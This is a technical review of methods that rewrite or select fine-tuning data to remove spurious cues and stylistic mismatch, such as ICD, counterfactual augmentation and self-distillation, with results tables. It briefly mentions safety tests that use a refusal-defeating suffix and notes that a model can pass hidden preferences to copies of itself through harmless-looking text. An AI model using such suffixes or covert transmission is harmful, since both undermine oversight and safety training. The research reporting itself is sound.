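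Current models often fail to change their default format when asked. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first recorded how ten models answered 910 questions without formatting instructions, then tested instructions that went against each model's habits, such as forbidding bullet points when its first answer had used them. A model succeeded only if it made the change in every version of the question that required it. The models' combined scores ranged from 34% to 65%. The best model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 80% of single changes but only 50% of sets of three. The researchers had removed the easiest instructions, so these rates are lower than they would be in ordinary use. The results don't show where the habits came from, but they show that a default layout can be hard to override, even in models much newer than those ReAlign used.

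Rewriting can also unintentionally make wording more uniform. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares telling language models to improve a personal narrative with telling them only to rewrite it. All 13 stylistic markers moved in the same direction under both prompts. Rewriting answers to a format that specifies only headings and lists may therefore also add the rewriter's usual phrases.

ReAlign probably both removes accidental variation within a task and strengthens the association between task and layout. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users want a different format. For a tool that only writes emails, the association is probably harmless. For a general assistant, rewriting can instead add variety. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, looked for kinds of text common in pretraining but rare in instruction data, and rewrote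 them as new instruction-answer pairs. This improved three open models across eight benchmarks.

A developer could also reformat only part of the data. If reformatting 5% of Alpaca's answers produces most of the gain in general alignment, the rest can keep their different layouts. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) gives another reason to mix styles. Models that see too many harmless instructions in one style may treat that style as a sign of harmless intent, and adding examples without the style reduced the resulting safety problem.

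## Rewriting examples until a cue predicts nothing

ReAlign gives all answers to a task the same layout without checking whether the old layout predicted anything. In information gain-guided causal intervention debiasing (ICD), the method Sun and colleagues propose, the researchers first identify a cue and count how often it accompanies each answer. They then have a language model rewrite just enough examples to make the counts equal, so that the cue gives no information about the answer.

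The researchers first tune a base model on the original data, so that it picks up whatever shortcuts the data allows. They use this model to find the cues, then rewrite part of the dataset. Finally, they tune a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten data.

### Finding cues in a model's mistakes

The search uses causal-guided active learning, which Du, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, and works without a list of suspected cues. It looks for two examples that have different correct answers but nearly identical hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the text before it answers. Whatever the two hidden states have in common can't be what determines the correct answer, and it may be a cue.

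Du and colleagues keep a pair only if the model gives the same answer to both examples, is right about one, and assigns a low probability to the correct answer on the other. For each pair, they keep the numbers that are nearly equal in the two examples' hidden states and set the rest to zero. They compress the resulting lists to two dimensions and group those that lie close together. GPT-4 then reads pairs from each group, five at a time, and describes what the examples share.

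Llama 2 13B Chat answered "entailment" for both examples in a pair from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In the first, the hypothesis repeated a claim about sewing speed from the premise, so the answer was right. In the second, the premise was "That was Robert Frost" and the hypothesis was "Robert Frost was a poet", which the premise doesn't establish. The researchers attribute the mistake to word overlap. But only three of the hypothesis's five words appear in the premise, and Frost was a poet, so the model may have answered from general knowledge.

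The filters can also let through pairs that reveal no cue. If a model answered "entailment" to everything, a pair would pass whenever one example was an entailment and the other wasn't. The main experiments used 10,000 to 30,000 pairs, but these contained only 30 to 70 different mistakes.

Still, some evidence suggests that the cues are real. When the researchers told Llama 2 13B Chat to disregard the cues their automatic search had found in MNLI, its score on HANS, a test set where known inference shortcuts fail, rose from 52.9% to 55.5%. A prompt that named known cues instead raised it to 55.0%. Nearly all of the gain from the automatic search came from the word-overlap examples, where accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.9%.

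### From zero information gain to equal counts

Once the researchers have a cue, they need a target for the rewriting. With $Y$ for the answer and $B$ for the cue, one can write the information gain as

$$IG(Y,B) = \sum_b P(b) \sum_y P(y \mid b) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid b)}{P(y)}$$

The inner sum measures how far the answers that accompany the cue value $b$ depart from the answers in the whole dataset. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total can therefore be zero only if, for every answer and every cue value that occurs,

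$$P(y \mid b) = P(y)$$

Sun and colleagues also want every answer to be equally common overall, so that a model can't do well by guessing the most frequent one. In that case $P(y)$ is the same for all answers, and so is $P(y \mid b)$. Multiplying by the number of examples with cue value $b$ turns these probabilities into counts:

$$N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b)$$

For a cue to predict nothing, each of its values must occur equally often with each answer, provided the answers are balanced to begin with. In an unbalanced set of 150 positive and 50 negative reviews, "not" could appear in 60 of the positive ones and 20 of the negative ones and still have zero information gain, because three quarters of the reviews are positive with or without the word. The researchers accept approximate equality because they think a model is unlikely to learn a very slight imbalance.

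They then use linear programming, a standard way to minimise a total under constraints, to find the smallest number of rewrites. In the earlier example of 200 reviews, "not" appears in 20 of the 100 positive reviews and 60 of the 100 negative ones. If $a$ positive reviews gain the word and $r$ negative reviews lose it, the counts are equal when

$$20 + a = 60 - r$$

so $a + r = 40$. The developer has to rewrite at least 40 reviews, but any split between adding and removing satisfies the condition.

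The model being trained also does the rewriting, prompted with a few examples. In one positive film review, changing "remembering" to "cannot forget" adds a negation and keeps the verdict. The model itself or a simple metric then checks whether the new text has the intended cue value. If it doesn't, the model tries again, stopping after three failures. This check is for the cue, so a rewrite that accidentally changed the verdict might still pass.

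Some cues have too many possible values to count. If nearly all the answers to a set of questions are famous people, a model could learn to favour famous people. The researchers sort the people into well-known and less-known groups, then change some answers until the two groups are equally common. Changing an answer replaces the person as well as the cue, which is harmless if the question comes with a passage that the rewriter can change to match. For a general-knowledge question, the new answer would probably be false.

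### Results for Llama and Gemma

Sun and colleagues built their training data from LIMA and 10,000 examples from each of five datasets in the FLAN collection. The five datasets cover inference (MNLI), deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), sentiment (SST-2) and question answering (SQuAD and TriviaQA). They could not apply ICD to LIMA, the part of the data that most resembles ordinary assistant training, because the search for cues needs standard answers and LIMA's open-ended dialogues have none.

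ICD has been compared with plain tuning and with *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024), another rewriting method. RAZOR scores each text by how much its words and their positions differ from those in texts with another label, giving more weight to words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes several new versions of each of the highest-scoring texts and checks that they keep the original label. The version with the lowest score then replaces the original. The process repeats until texts with different labels are as similar as possible by this measure.

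In a fact-checking dataset where negated claims are often false, rewriting with Razor cut occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36%. The accuracy of BERT, an older text classifier, rose from 64.1% to 66.7% on test claims without the usual cues, though the spread between runs was one to two points. Yang and colleagues say that Razor needs no prior knowledge of a dataset's biases, but Sun and colleagues class it as a method that does. Razor doesn't need a list of cues, but it assumes that cues consist of words and their positions.

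The table gives the percentage of correct answers for plain tuning, Razor and ICD, in that order. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, inference, same source as training | 84.3 / 84.5 / 83.8 | 76.2 / 76.3 / 75.7 |
| SNLI, inference, different source | 71.2 / 72.4 / 75.2 | 63.6 / 64.3 / 65.8 |
| HANS, inference, shortcuts fail | 69.4 / 70.1 / 72.3 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 67.0 |
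| QQP, same meaning, same source as training | 86.3 / 85.5 / 85.7 | 87.0 / 86.5 / 86.5 |
| MRPC, same meaning, different source | 75.3 / 75.0 / 77.4 | 73.4 / 72.5 / 75.4 |
| PAWS, same meaning, shortcuts fail | 62.2 / 61.9 / 65.3 | 57.1 / 56.6 / 60.5 |
| IMDB, sentiment, different source | 95.4 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 95.4 / 95.5 / 95.7 |
| SQuAD 2, question answering, different source | 86.6 / 86.7 / 87.0 | 84.9 / 85.0 / 85.2 |

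Llama's gains on HANS and PAWS are modest but well above the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points. ICD removed a little under a tenth of the plainly tuned model's mistakes on each set, so either most of the shortcut remained or most of the mistakes had other causes. The slight loss on MNLI and QQP is expected. Their test examples come from the same source as the training data and still contain the cues, so a model that relies less on the cues misses some examples it could have got right by using them.

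Gemma also improved when trained on the examples that Llama had rewritten, so the benefit doesn't require the rewriter and the trained model to be the same. However, Gemma gained only about half as much as Llama on HANS.

Scores for sentiment and question answering barely changed. The researchers had no challenge test set for either task, so ICD may have weakened a shortcut that the available tests couldn't expose. There may also have been little to weaken, since the plainly tuned model already classified more than 95% of film reviews correctly.

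The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where Llama's score rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. It isn't obvious why balancing cues in these four tasks would help so much with misconceptions, and a side effect of the rewriting could be responsible. One could test this by training a model on data in which the rewriter had reworded the same number of examples without changing the balance of the cue. Razor is a partial control because it also replaces examples with machine-written text, and it gained only 0.7 points on HANS and 0.9 on TruthfulQA. But it chooses different examples and rewrites them for a different reason.

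### When the rewritten reviews are recognisable

The counts cover one cue at a time and leave out any other traces of the rewriting. Language models often leave recognisable traces in text they rewrite. Suppose a model can tell which of the 200 reviews the rewriter changed. The table gives the number of positive and negative reviews among the changed and unchanged reviews for three ways of balancing "not".

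| Group | 40 positives gain "not" | 20 positives gain it, 20 negatives lose it | 40 positives gain it, 40 negatives are reworded but keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, with "not" | 40 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| Rewritten, without "not" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Untouched, with "not" | 20 / 60 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 |
| Untouched, without "not" | 40 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

In the first plan, "not" appears in 60 positive and 60 negative reviews, so its information gain falls from 0.12 bits to zero. But all 40 rewritten reviews are positive. Of the 160 untouched ones, 60 are positive and 100 negative, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty. The trace of rewriting therefore has an information gain of

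$$1 - \left(\tfrac{40}{200} \times 0 + \tfrac{160}{200} \times 0.954\right) \approx 0.24$$

This is about twice the gain that the rewriting removed. The old cue also remains in the unrewritten reviews, where "not" still appears with 60 negative verdicts and 20 positive ones. Most reviews that the model classifies in use will not have been rewritten, so if it learned to treat the two kinds of text differently, it could still use the shortcut on them.

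The second plan splits the rewrites evenly between positive and negative reviews, so the trace of rewriting alone doesn't predict the label. But the trace and the word "not" together still predict it, because a rewritten review with "not" is always positive and one without it is always negative. The two features combined give 0.24 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.28 in the first plan.

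The third plan removes the problem by also rewording 40 negative reviews while keeping their "not". Every row then has as many positive reviews as negative ones, so the label can't be predicted from the word, the trace, or both together. The plan requires 80 rewrites instead of 40, and it works only if plain rewording leaves the same trace as adding a negation.

These numbers are invented, so they don't show that ICD's data had this fault. No language model rewrote the sentences in HANS, so ICD's gains on it are some evidence that its models had not simply kept their shortcuts for text that wasn't rewritten.

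### Changing the label instead of the cue

ICD changes the cue and keeps the label. In an older approach, counterfactually augmented data, people instead make the smallest edit that changes an example's correct label, and the model trains on both versions. Anything the edit leaves unchanged then appears once with each label and predicts neither, which should neutralise even cues that nobody has noticed.

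Unfortunately, rewriting also stops useful evidence from predicting the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise in which a lady's two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction. A model trained on this pair can learn that only the verb matters. It might then miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children, since the number was the same in both training examples.

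They show how this happens with a simple linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let each feature have an average value of $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is the strength of its link to the label. An edit that leaves a feature alone keeps its average at $y\mu$ but changes the label to $-y$. The average product of label and feature over the two versions is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(y \cdot y\mu + (-y) \cdot y\mu\right) = 0$$

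so the feature no longer correlates with the label. This holds for spurious features and for valid ones that the editor didn't touch, and the linear model gives both a weight of zero. Under some simplifying assumptions, Joshi and He prove that the augmented data is worse than ordinary data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal (the squared length of the vector of averages).

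Their experiments with RoBERTa fit this account. They trained it either on 1,400 ordinary inference examples or on 700 examples and 700 edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. The model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. The model trained on ordinary examples scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same tests. When the researchers mixed more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size, accuracy rose on a different inference dataset.

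For natural language inference, edited examples beat the same number of ordinary ones only when the training set has fewer than about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise finds no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, and reports that edited examples can make models less robust on challenge examples.

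The editing also strengthened known cues that it was supposed to remove. After the crowd workers' edits, hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to create one. Joshi and He tested models on hypotheses that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

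### Language models as editors

Language models make such edits much cheaper, and a developer can tell them which part of the example to change. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first looks for word pairs in the hypotheses that predict a label. For a word pair $w$ and a label $l$, the score is

$$\log(\text{count}(w,l)) \cdot \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

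The top word pair for contradictions in SNLI is "in the" under the usual version of this score, because that version gives more weight to frequency. Taking the logarithm of the count moves "nobody is" to the top. "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 contradictions and in no example with another label.

GPT-5 mini then edits the premise to change the label and leaves the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moves two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Because the hypothesis stays the same, each word pair in it now appears with two different labels. The model also can't get the label it needs by adding a negation to the hypothesis, as the crowd workers could. Two language models check the edits, and Román Jaimes discards any they disagree on.

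He used the results to train ELECTRA-Small, a small text classifier. The training set had 14,631 originals, their 14,631 edited versions, and an equal number of ordinary examples, sampled again for each pass through the data so that the model wouldn't forget the original task. This mixture may also reduce the problem Joshi and He describe, because the ordinary examples still contain the valid evidence that the edits leave unchanged.

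The test measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell one point to 88.4%. The gain is large, but the 468 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. The original examples with "nobody is" are all contradictions and their edited versions are all entailments, so a model that could recognise a machine-edited premise could label all of these correctly without comparing the premise with the hypothesis, much as in the second plan for the film reviews. A challenge set written by people would show how much of the gain is real.

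### Checking that the model uses the cue

Rewriting examples to remove a cue helps only if the model uses that cue, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this before correcting anything. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits the pattern out of individual examples while keeping the correct label, and *UNMASK* measures whether the trained model's probability for the associated label falls.

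On MNLI, this process found ten cues, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, yet neither model used it. Judged by information gain alone, this pattern would have looked like a priority for rewriting.

On two sets of film reviews, they could test 13 strongly predictive patterns, and BERT relied on none of them by this measure. That is consistent with ICD's lack of effect on sentiment, though the models differ and Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test only once. They explain the result by saying that words of praise and blame are part of what the task measures. However, a model that relies on such words can also show little change when an editor replaces one with another that expresses the same opinion.

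The edits are not perfectly controlled. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit can't remove a cue and keep everything else in the text fixed. They usually removed several cues together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

They train on the existing examples rather than the edited texts, using the cues to reweight those examples and combining the main model during training with a simpler one that sees only the cues. This raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points from 74.5%. These figures aren't comparable with Llama's 2.9-point gain from ICD, because the models and training sets differ. Still, a developer who has found a cue can reduce its influence without rewriting anything, and so without adding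 a rewriter's traces.

Searching for cues in code-like form also works on some open-ended answers. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench2, a human preference dataset with chosen and rejected answers to each prompt. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not involve particular words, and length and formatting were the most prominent. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal was almost certain to be the chosen answer. The search works on this dataset because "chosen" and "rejected" serve as labels. LIMA has only one answer per prompt, so a layout or stock phrase cannot be balanced across labels.

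## Rewriting answers in the trained model's own style

A developer can still rewrite answers that have no labels to balance, such as those in LIMA. When many people write the examples, a model has to learn each writer's vocabulary, sentence length and layout along with the content. If the model first restates every answer in its own words and then trains on the restatements, most of what is left to learn should be content.

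### Perplexity and the cost of an unfamiliar word

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an instruction $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, it is

$$PPL(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an answer with lower perplexity also has a lower average loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

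*Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (Jing, Fei and Lu, 2025) gives the example of a picture of people flying kites. The training answer begins "The image showcases", but the model would have written "The image depicts". Suppose each word is one token and the model gives "depicts" a probability of 0.6, "showcases" 0.05, and each of the other four words in "The image depicts a kite" 0.5. Replacing "depicts" with "showcases" hardly changes the meaning, but it raises the average loss from 0.66 to 1.15 and the perplexity from 1.93 to 3.17.

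Training also pushes harder on the unfamiliar word, because the push on the score of the example's token is proportional to $1 - P$, which is 0.95 for "showcases" and 0.4 for "depicts". Over thousands of answers, these pushes move the model away from its earlier way of writing, and supporters of self-rewriting think this shift damages its other abilities. However, low perplexity does not guarantee quality, because a model's own mistakes also tend to have low perplexity.

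### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned the idea into a method for training a chat model further. They mostly used Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already gone through instruction tuning and could therefore follow a request to rewrite. The procedure is:

- The model receives an instruction and the original answer, labelled as a reference, and writes its own response with the reference as a guide.
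- For maths problems, a script compares the final result with the original one. If they differ, the original answer stays in the dataset.
- The model then trains on the instruction and the new response, without the reference.

The researchers compared this with training the same model on the original answers. They used OpenFunctions, in which the model turns a request into a call to a software function; GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems; and MagiCoder, a coding dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests after training on the original answers and after training on the rewritten ones. HumanEval is a programming test.

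| Trained on | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | 34.8 / 36.6 | 21.5 / 29.1 | 9.8 / 15.2 |
| GSM8K | 17.9 / 17.9 | 31.9 / 34.4 | 12.2 / 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | 3.6 / 8.0 | 23.2 / 24.9 | 18.9 / 18.3 |

After training on the original function calls, the model's arithmetic and programming scores fell by about a quarter. With rewritten answers, its arithmetic score barely fell and its programming score rose slightly. Even with rewritten answers, though, training on MagiCoder more than halved the function-calling score.

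Some of these differences come from very few questions. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model solved 22 before training, 16 after training on the original function calls and 25 after training on the rewritten ones. The function-calling scores are all multiples of 1/112, so the lead of 36.6% over 34.8% is probably two questions. The evidence that rewriting preserves the model's other abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves function calling.

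The effects on safety and general helpfulness were larger. To test safety, the researchers gave the models harmful requests, both as written and with an added suffix designed to defeat refusals. They measured helpfulness by the win rate against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table again lists the result for original answers first.

| Trained on | Safe answers (%) | Safe answers with suffix (%) | Win rate (%) |
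|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 | 23.4 / 66.7 |
| Alpaca | 86.5 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 86.2 | 27.6 / 65.1 |
| LIMA | 81.4 / 94.4 | 58.1 / 78.1 | 41.3 / 59.4 |
| OpenHermes | 91.5 / 96.0 | 61.5 / 87.5 | 65.3 / 72.9 |

Even training on arithmetic problems made the model less safe, and rewriting the answers restored only part of the lost safety. The safety measure also depends on style, because it matches keywords, presumably stock refusal phrases. A model that refused in different words could therefore be classified as unsafe.

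Style probably explains much of the change in win rate too. One Alpaca instruction asks for three types of machine learning algorithm. The original answer names them in a sentence, while the model's rewrite is a numbered list with a paragraph on each. A model trained on the originals learns to give brief answers, which GPT-4 tends to score lower, while a model trained on the rewrites keeps writing long lists. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of answer, which also suggests that training on the originals mainly changed how the model answered.

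When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers, a larger share of rewritten ones led to less forgetting and smaller changes to the model's parameters. Two versions of the rewriting prompt gave similar results. Rewriting made less difference for the newest model they tried, Llama 3 8B Instruct. After training on OpenFunctions, its arithmetic score fell from 81.6% to 77.8% with the original answers and to 79.5% with the rewritten ones.

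### Familiarity, detail and length

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) asked why small models often learn more from GPT-4's answers than from answers written by people. They attribute this to familiarity, meaning that the answers have low perplexity for the trained model before training starts. The usual explanation is that GPT-4 spells out more steps.

They tuned Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat on up to 1,000 examples per task, using several versions of the same answers. The table shows the results for Mistral on GSM8K and on algebra problems from MATH. Each cell gives the average number of tokens, the perplexity and the percentage of correct answers after training.

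| Training answers | GSM8K | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 129 / 4.54 / 43.4 | 163 / 5.83 / 20.6 |
| GPT-4's own answers | 180 / 2.35 / 59.7 | 329 / 2.20 / 30.2 |
| Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 | 157 / 4.77 / 47.1 | 267 / 3.51 / 31.0 |
| GPT-4's step-by-step answers | 283 / 2.27 / 57.4 | 452 / 2.25 / 23.9 |
| Human solutions with detailed steps added by GPT-4 | 315 / 2.59 / 50.6 | 484 / 2.62 / 22.3 |

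Length and detail can't explain these results, because the two longest kinds of algebra answer improved Mistral much less than GPT-4's ordinary answers. Perplexity doesn't explain the algebra results either. The step-by-step answers had almost the same perplexity as the ordinary ones but led to a score six points lower, while the reworded human solutions had a higher perplexity and led to the best score. GPT-4's rewording of the GSM8K solutions also helped, even though it slightly raised their perplexity.

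A more direct test was meant to change the wording but keep the content. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased their own answers. For each question, the researchers put the version with lower perplexity in one training set and the other version in a second set. Training on the lower-perplexity set led to higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of writer, trained model and task, by 0.1 to 10.7 points.

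This supports the familiarity explanation, but the sets may have differed in more than wording. With Claude as the writer, the scores for the familiar set were identical to those for Claude's unparaphrased answers in all six combinations, so the comparison was probably between original answers and paraphrases of them. Any mistakes or awkward reasoning introduced by paraphrasing would also have lowered the scores, and the researchers don't describe checking for them.

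Ren and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model's style the answers are in. The model being trained answered each question, and GPT-4 corrected any mistakes with as few changes as possible. After training on its own corrected answers, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra, close to its scores with GPT-4's answers. But Mistral did better on three of five tasks when trained on Llama's corrected answers instead of its own. Llama did better with its own on four of the five. Ren and colleagues think language models are generally familiar with one another's writing, perhaps because their training data overlap. If so, a developer could use a stronger model as the rewriter.

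### Rewriting and reviewing visual instructions

Jing and colleagues reached a different conclusion with models that answer questions about images. Each of these models contains an ordinary language model that produces the text, and the researchers had this language model rewrite its own training answers. They completed the work in November 2023, although the paper dates from 2025.

They worked on the training set of LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text model, and did not rewrite answers that had to be a single word, an option letter or a coordinate. The 158,000 open-ended conversations, about a quarter of the visual examples, contain 361,000 question-answer rounds. For each round, the language model received the question and the answer, but not the image. They prompted it to revise the answer "in your writing style without changing the semantic meaning", or to leave the answer unchanged if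 it already fitted. They also had it explain its revision, mainly because the models tended to add comments anyway and a fixed format made these easier to remove.

A revised answer had to pass two checks. A script first rejected it if the required headings were missing or if it contained phrases such as "original answer" or "semantic meaning", which suggest that comments had got into the text. The same language model then compared the two versions and was supposed to reject any change of meaning, any added or missing information, and any mismatch with its own style. The revised answer replaced the original in the dataset only if this review contained the sentence "The Revised Answer is fine".

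The reviewer rejected less than 1% of the rewritten answers. The errors in the rejected answers included two female skiers who had become male and green street signs that had become red. The low rejection rate doesn't prove that the rest were accurate, because the same model rewrote and reviewed the answers. One of the paper's examples of successful rewriting changes a wine glass from "half full" to "partially filled", which loses information. Human raters checked only the style of the rewritten answers, and they judged it similar to the language model's own in more than 90% of their votes.

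The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA improved on all 12 visual benchmarks, for instance from 66.8% to 71.3% on science questions with images. QwenVL, another image-and-text model, also improved on all 12, but often by only a few tenths of a point. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA improved on seven, stayed level on three and got worse on two, although the researchers claim gains on ten.

To test whether style caused the gains, the researchers swapped the rewritten datasets so that each model trained on answers in the other's style.

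| Benchmark | LLaVA 7B: original / own style / QwenVL's style | QwenVL: original / own style / LLaVA's style |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 / 62.9 / 62.4 | 63.0 / 63.1 / 61.8 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 / 58.8 / 57.9 | 62.6 / 62.9 / 61.9 |
| MMBench | 64.3 / 66.6 / 64.4 | 71.6 / 72.0 / 71.3 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 / 67.5 / 63.8 | 70.5 / 72.3 / 71.0 |

This is a good control because both datasets were rewritten in the same way. If rewriting had helped by tidying up the answers, the other model's versions should have helped too, but they mostly didn't. The result doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues' success with GPT-4, whose better solutions may have outweighed any difference in style, whereas the two rewriters here were of similar size and were given only the text.

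Having the trained model's own language model rewrite the answers may matter more than asking it to use its own style. When Jing and colleagues asked LLaVA's language model to revise the answers without mentioning style, the score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions, rose to 66.2. The increase was about two thirds of the gain from the full method. Perplexity fell only from 3.41 to 3.40, compared with 3.30 for the full method. Asking instead for plain English suitable for children raised perplexity to 3.47 and lowered the score to 62.5.

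In *Align2LLaVA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined filtering with a similar rewrite-and-review step that rewrote the questions as well as the answers. They cut 158,000 examples to 14,000 and report equal or better results, but filtering may account for much of the benefit.

### Selecting consistent answers instead

A developer can also make a dataset more uniform without rewriting it, by keeping only the answers that already resemble one another. SCAR, Li and colleagues' method, ranks answers by two aspects of style. Linguistic form covers function words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected an answer's content is given the instruction, and can be estimated with perplexity. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably suggests merge sort or quicksort when asked for a sorting algorithm, whereas a person might suggest the obscure and very slow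 Stooge sort.

The ranker learns from three answers to each instruction: one by a person, one that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote from the human answer, and one that it wrote without any reference. It has to score the unaided answer above the rewrite, and the rewrite above the human answer. If $R$ is the score and $y^a$ should rank above $y^b$, the loss for the pair is

$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha - R(x,y^a) + R(x,y^b)\right)$$

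which is zero once the preferred answer leads by at least the margin $\alpha$. Only pairs in which both answers pass a quality threshold count. This threshold matters when the answers come from a weaker model. Without it, a ranker trained on Llama 2 13B Chat's answers tended to select consistent but wrong or unhelpful examples.

Two models scored higher after training on small, highly ranked selections than on the full datasets. OLMo 7B had a length-corrected win rate of 3.86% with all 320,000 examples, 5.64% with the top 5,000 and 4.08% with the top 2,500. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter coding model, scored 37.9% on programming tests with all 13,000 examples and 40.1% with the top 2,500. The full-data models were the developers' official releases, so other differences in training may have contributed. In another coding experiment, smaller selections usually lowered the score. Ranking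 also added little when all the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Selection doesn't change the answers, so it can't introduce mistakes into them, but it discards most of the examples. It may also strengthen a spurious cue. The ranker ranks answers higher when they resemble those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often use bullet points and similar transitions, so a common layout raises an answer's score. Rewriting keeps the unusual answers, as long as the rewriter doesn't replace their content with something more predictable.

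### Whether the original answer keeps mistakes out

One objection to self-rewriting is that a model trained on its own text will reinforce its errors and habits. Supporters reply that the model keeps the content of the original answer and changes only the wording.

Li and colleagues' data show how much an anchor can help, although their rewriters were not the models being trained. GPT-4 rated the correctness of samples of coding answers. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 1.70 when it answered alone and 2.68 when it rewrote a human answer. The human answers averaged 3.70, so the anchor closed about half of the gap between the model's own answers and the human ones. On LIMA's open-ended questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher without a human answer (4.16) than with one (4.00). An anchor seems most useful when the rewriter is weak and the task is easy to get wrong.

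Ren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on answers it had written with and without the human solutions as an anchor. In the first condition, Mistral rewrote the human solutions, with two of its own correct solutions as examples of style. In the second, it answered the questions without seeing the human solutions, with up to five attempts at each. In both conditions, a script discarded responses whose final answers were wrong. The table gives Mistral's accuracy after training. ECQA is a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions with written explanations.

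| Training answers | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Human answers rewritten by Mistral | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |

The anchor helped on arithmetic and especially on common-sense questions, where many of the unaided answers had reached the right option through poor reasoning. In algebra, only 24% of the rewritten solutions passed the check, even though Mistral was given the correct solution. On the same 240 problems, training on the original solutions gave a score of 17.4% and training on the rewritten ones gave 19.6%, so the new wording may have helped, but any gain was smaller than the loss from dropping the other 760 problems. The researchers left out Llama 2 13B Chat because it was too unreliable at this kind of rewriting.

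Checking the final result works only for questions that have one. In Yang and colleagues' example from LIMA, the model rewrote an explanation of how to take part of a list in Python. The rewrite incorrectly describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements, when it returns only the second from last. A rewrite can also keep mistakes from the original answer. One original answer in Dolly, a dataset written by people, classifies Tennessee as a city, and so does the rewrite.

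The effect on habits is harder to assess because none of these studies counted lists, stock openings or similar patterns before and after training. The printed examples suggest that self-rewriting adds some of these patterns. Yang and colleagues' model began a short arithmetic solution with "Here is the response:" and added an explanation to a function call that needed none. A model can also pass preferences to a copy of itself through text that looks harmless, and checking the content wouldn't reveal them.

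Self-rewriting is better suited to keeping new habits out of a model than to removing those it already has. If a chat model already answers in long lists, its rewrites will probably contain them too. To change a layout the model already favours, a developer would have to specify a different one in the rewriting prompt, as ReAlign does with its hand-written formats. The method also leaves the instructions unchanged, so any cue in them can still predict the answer.

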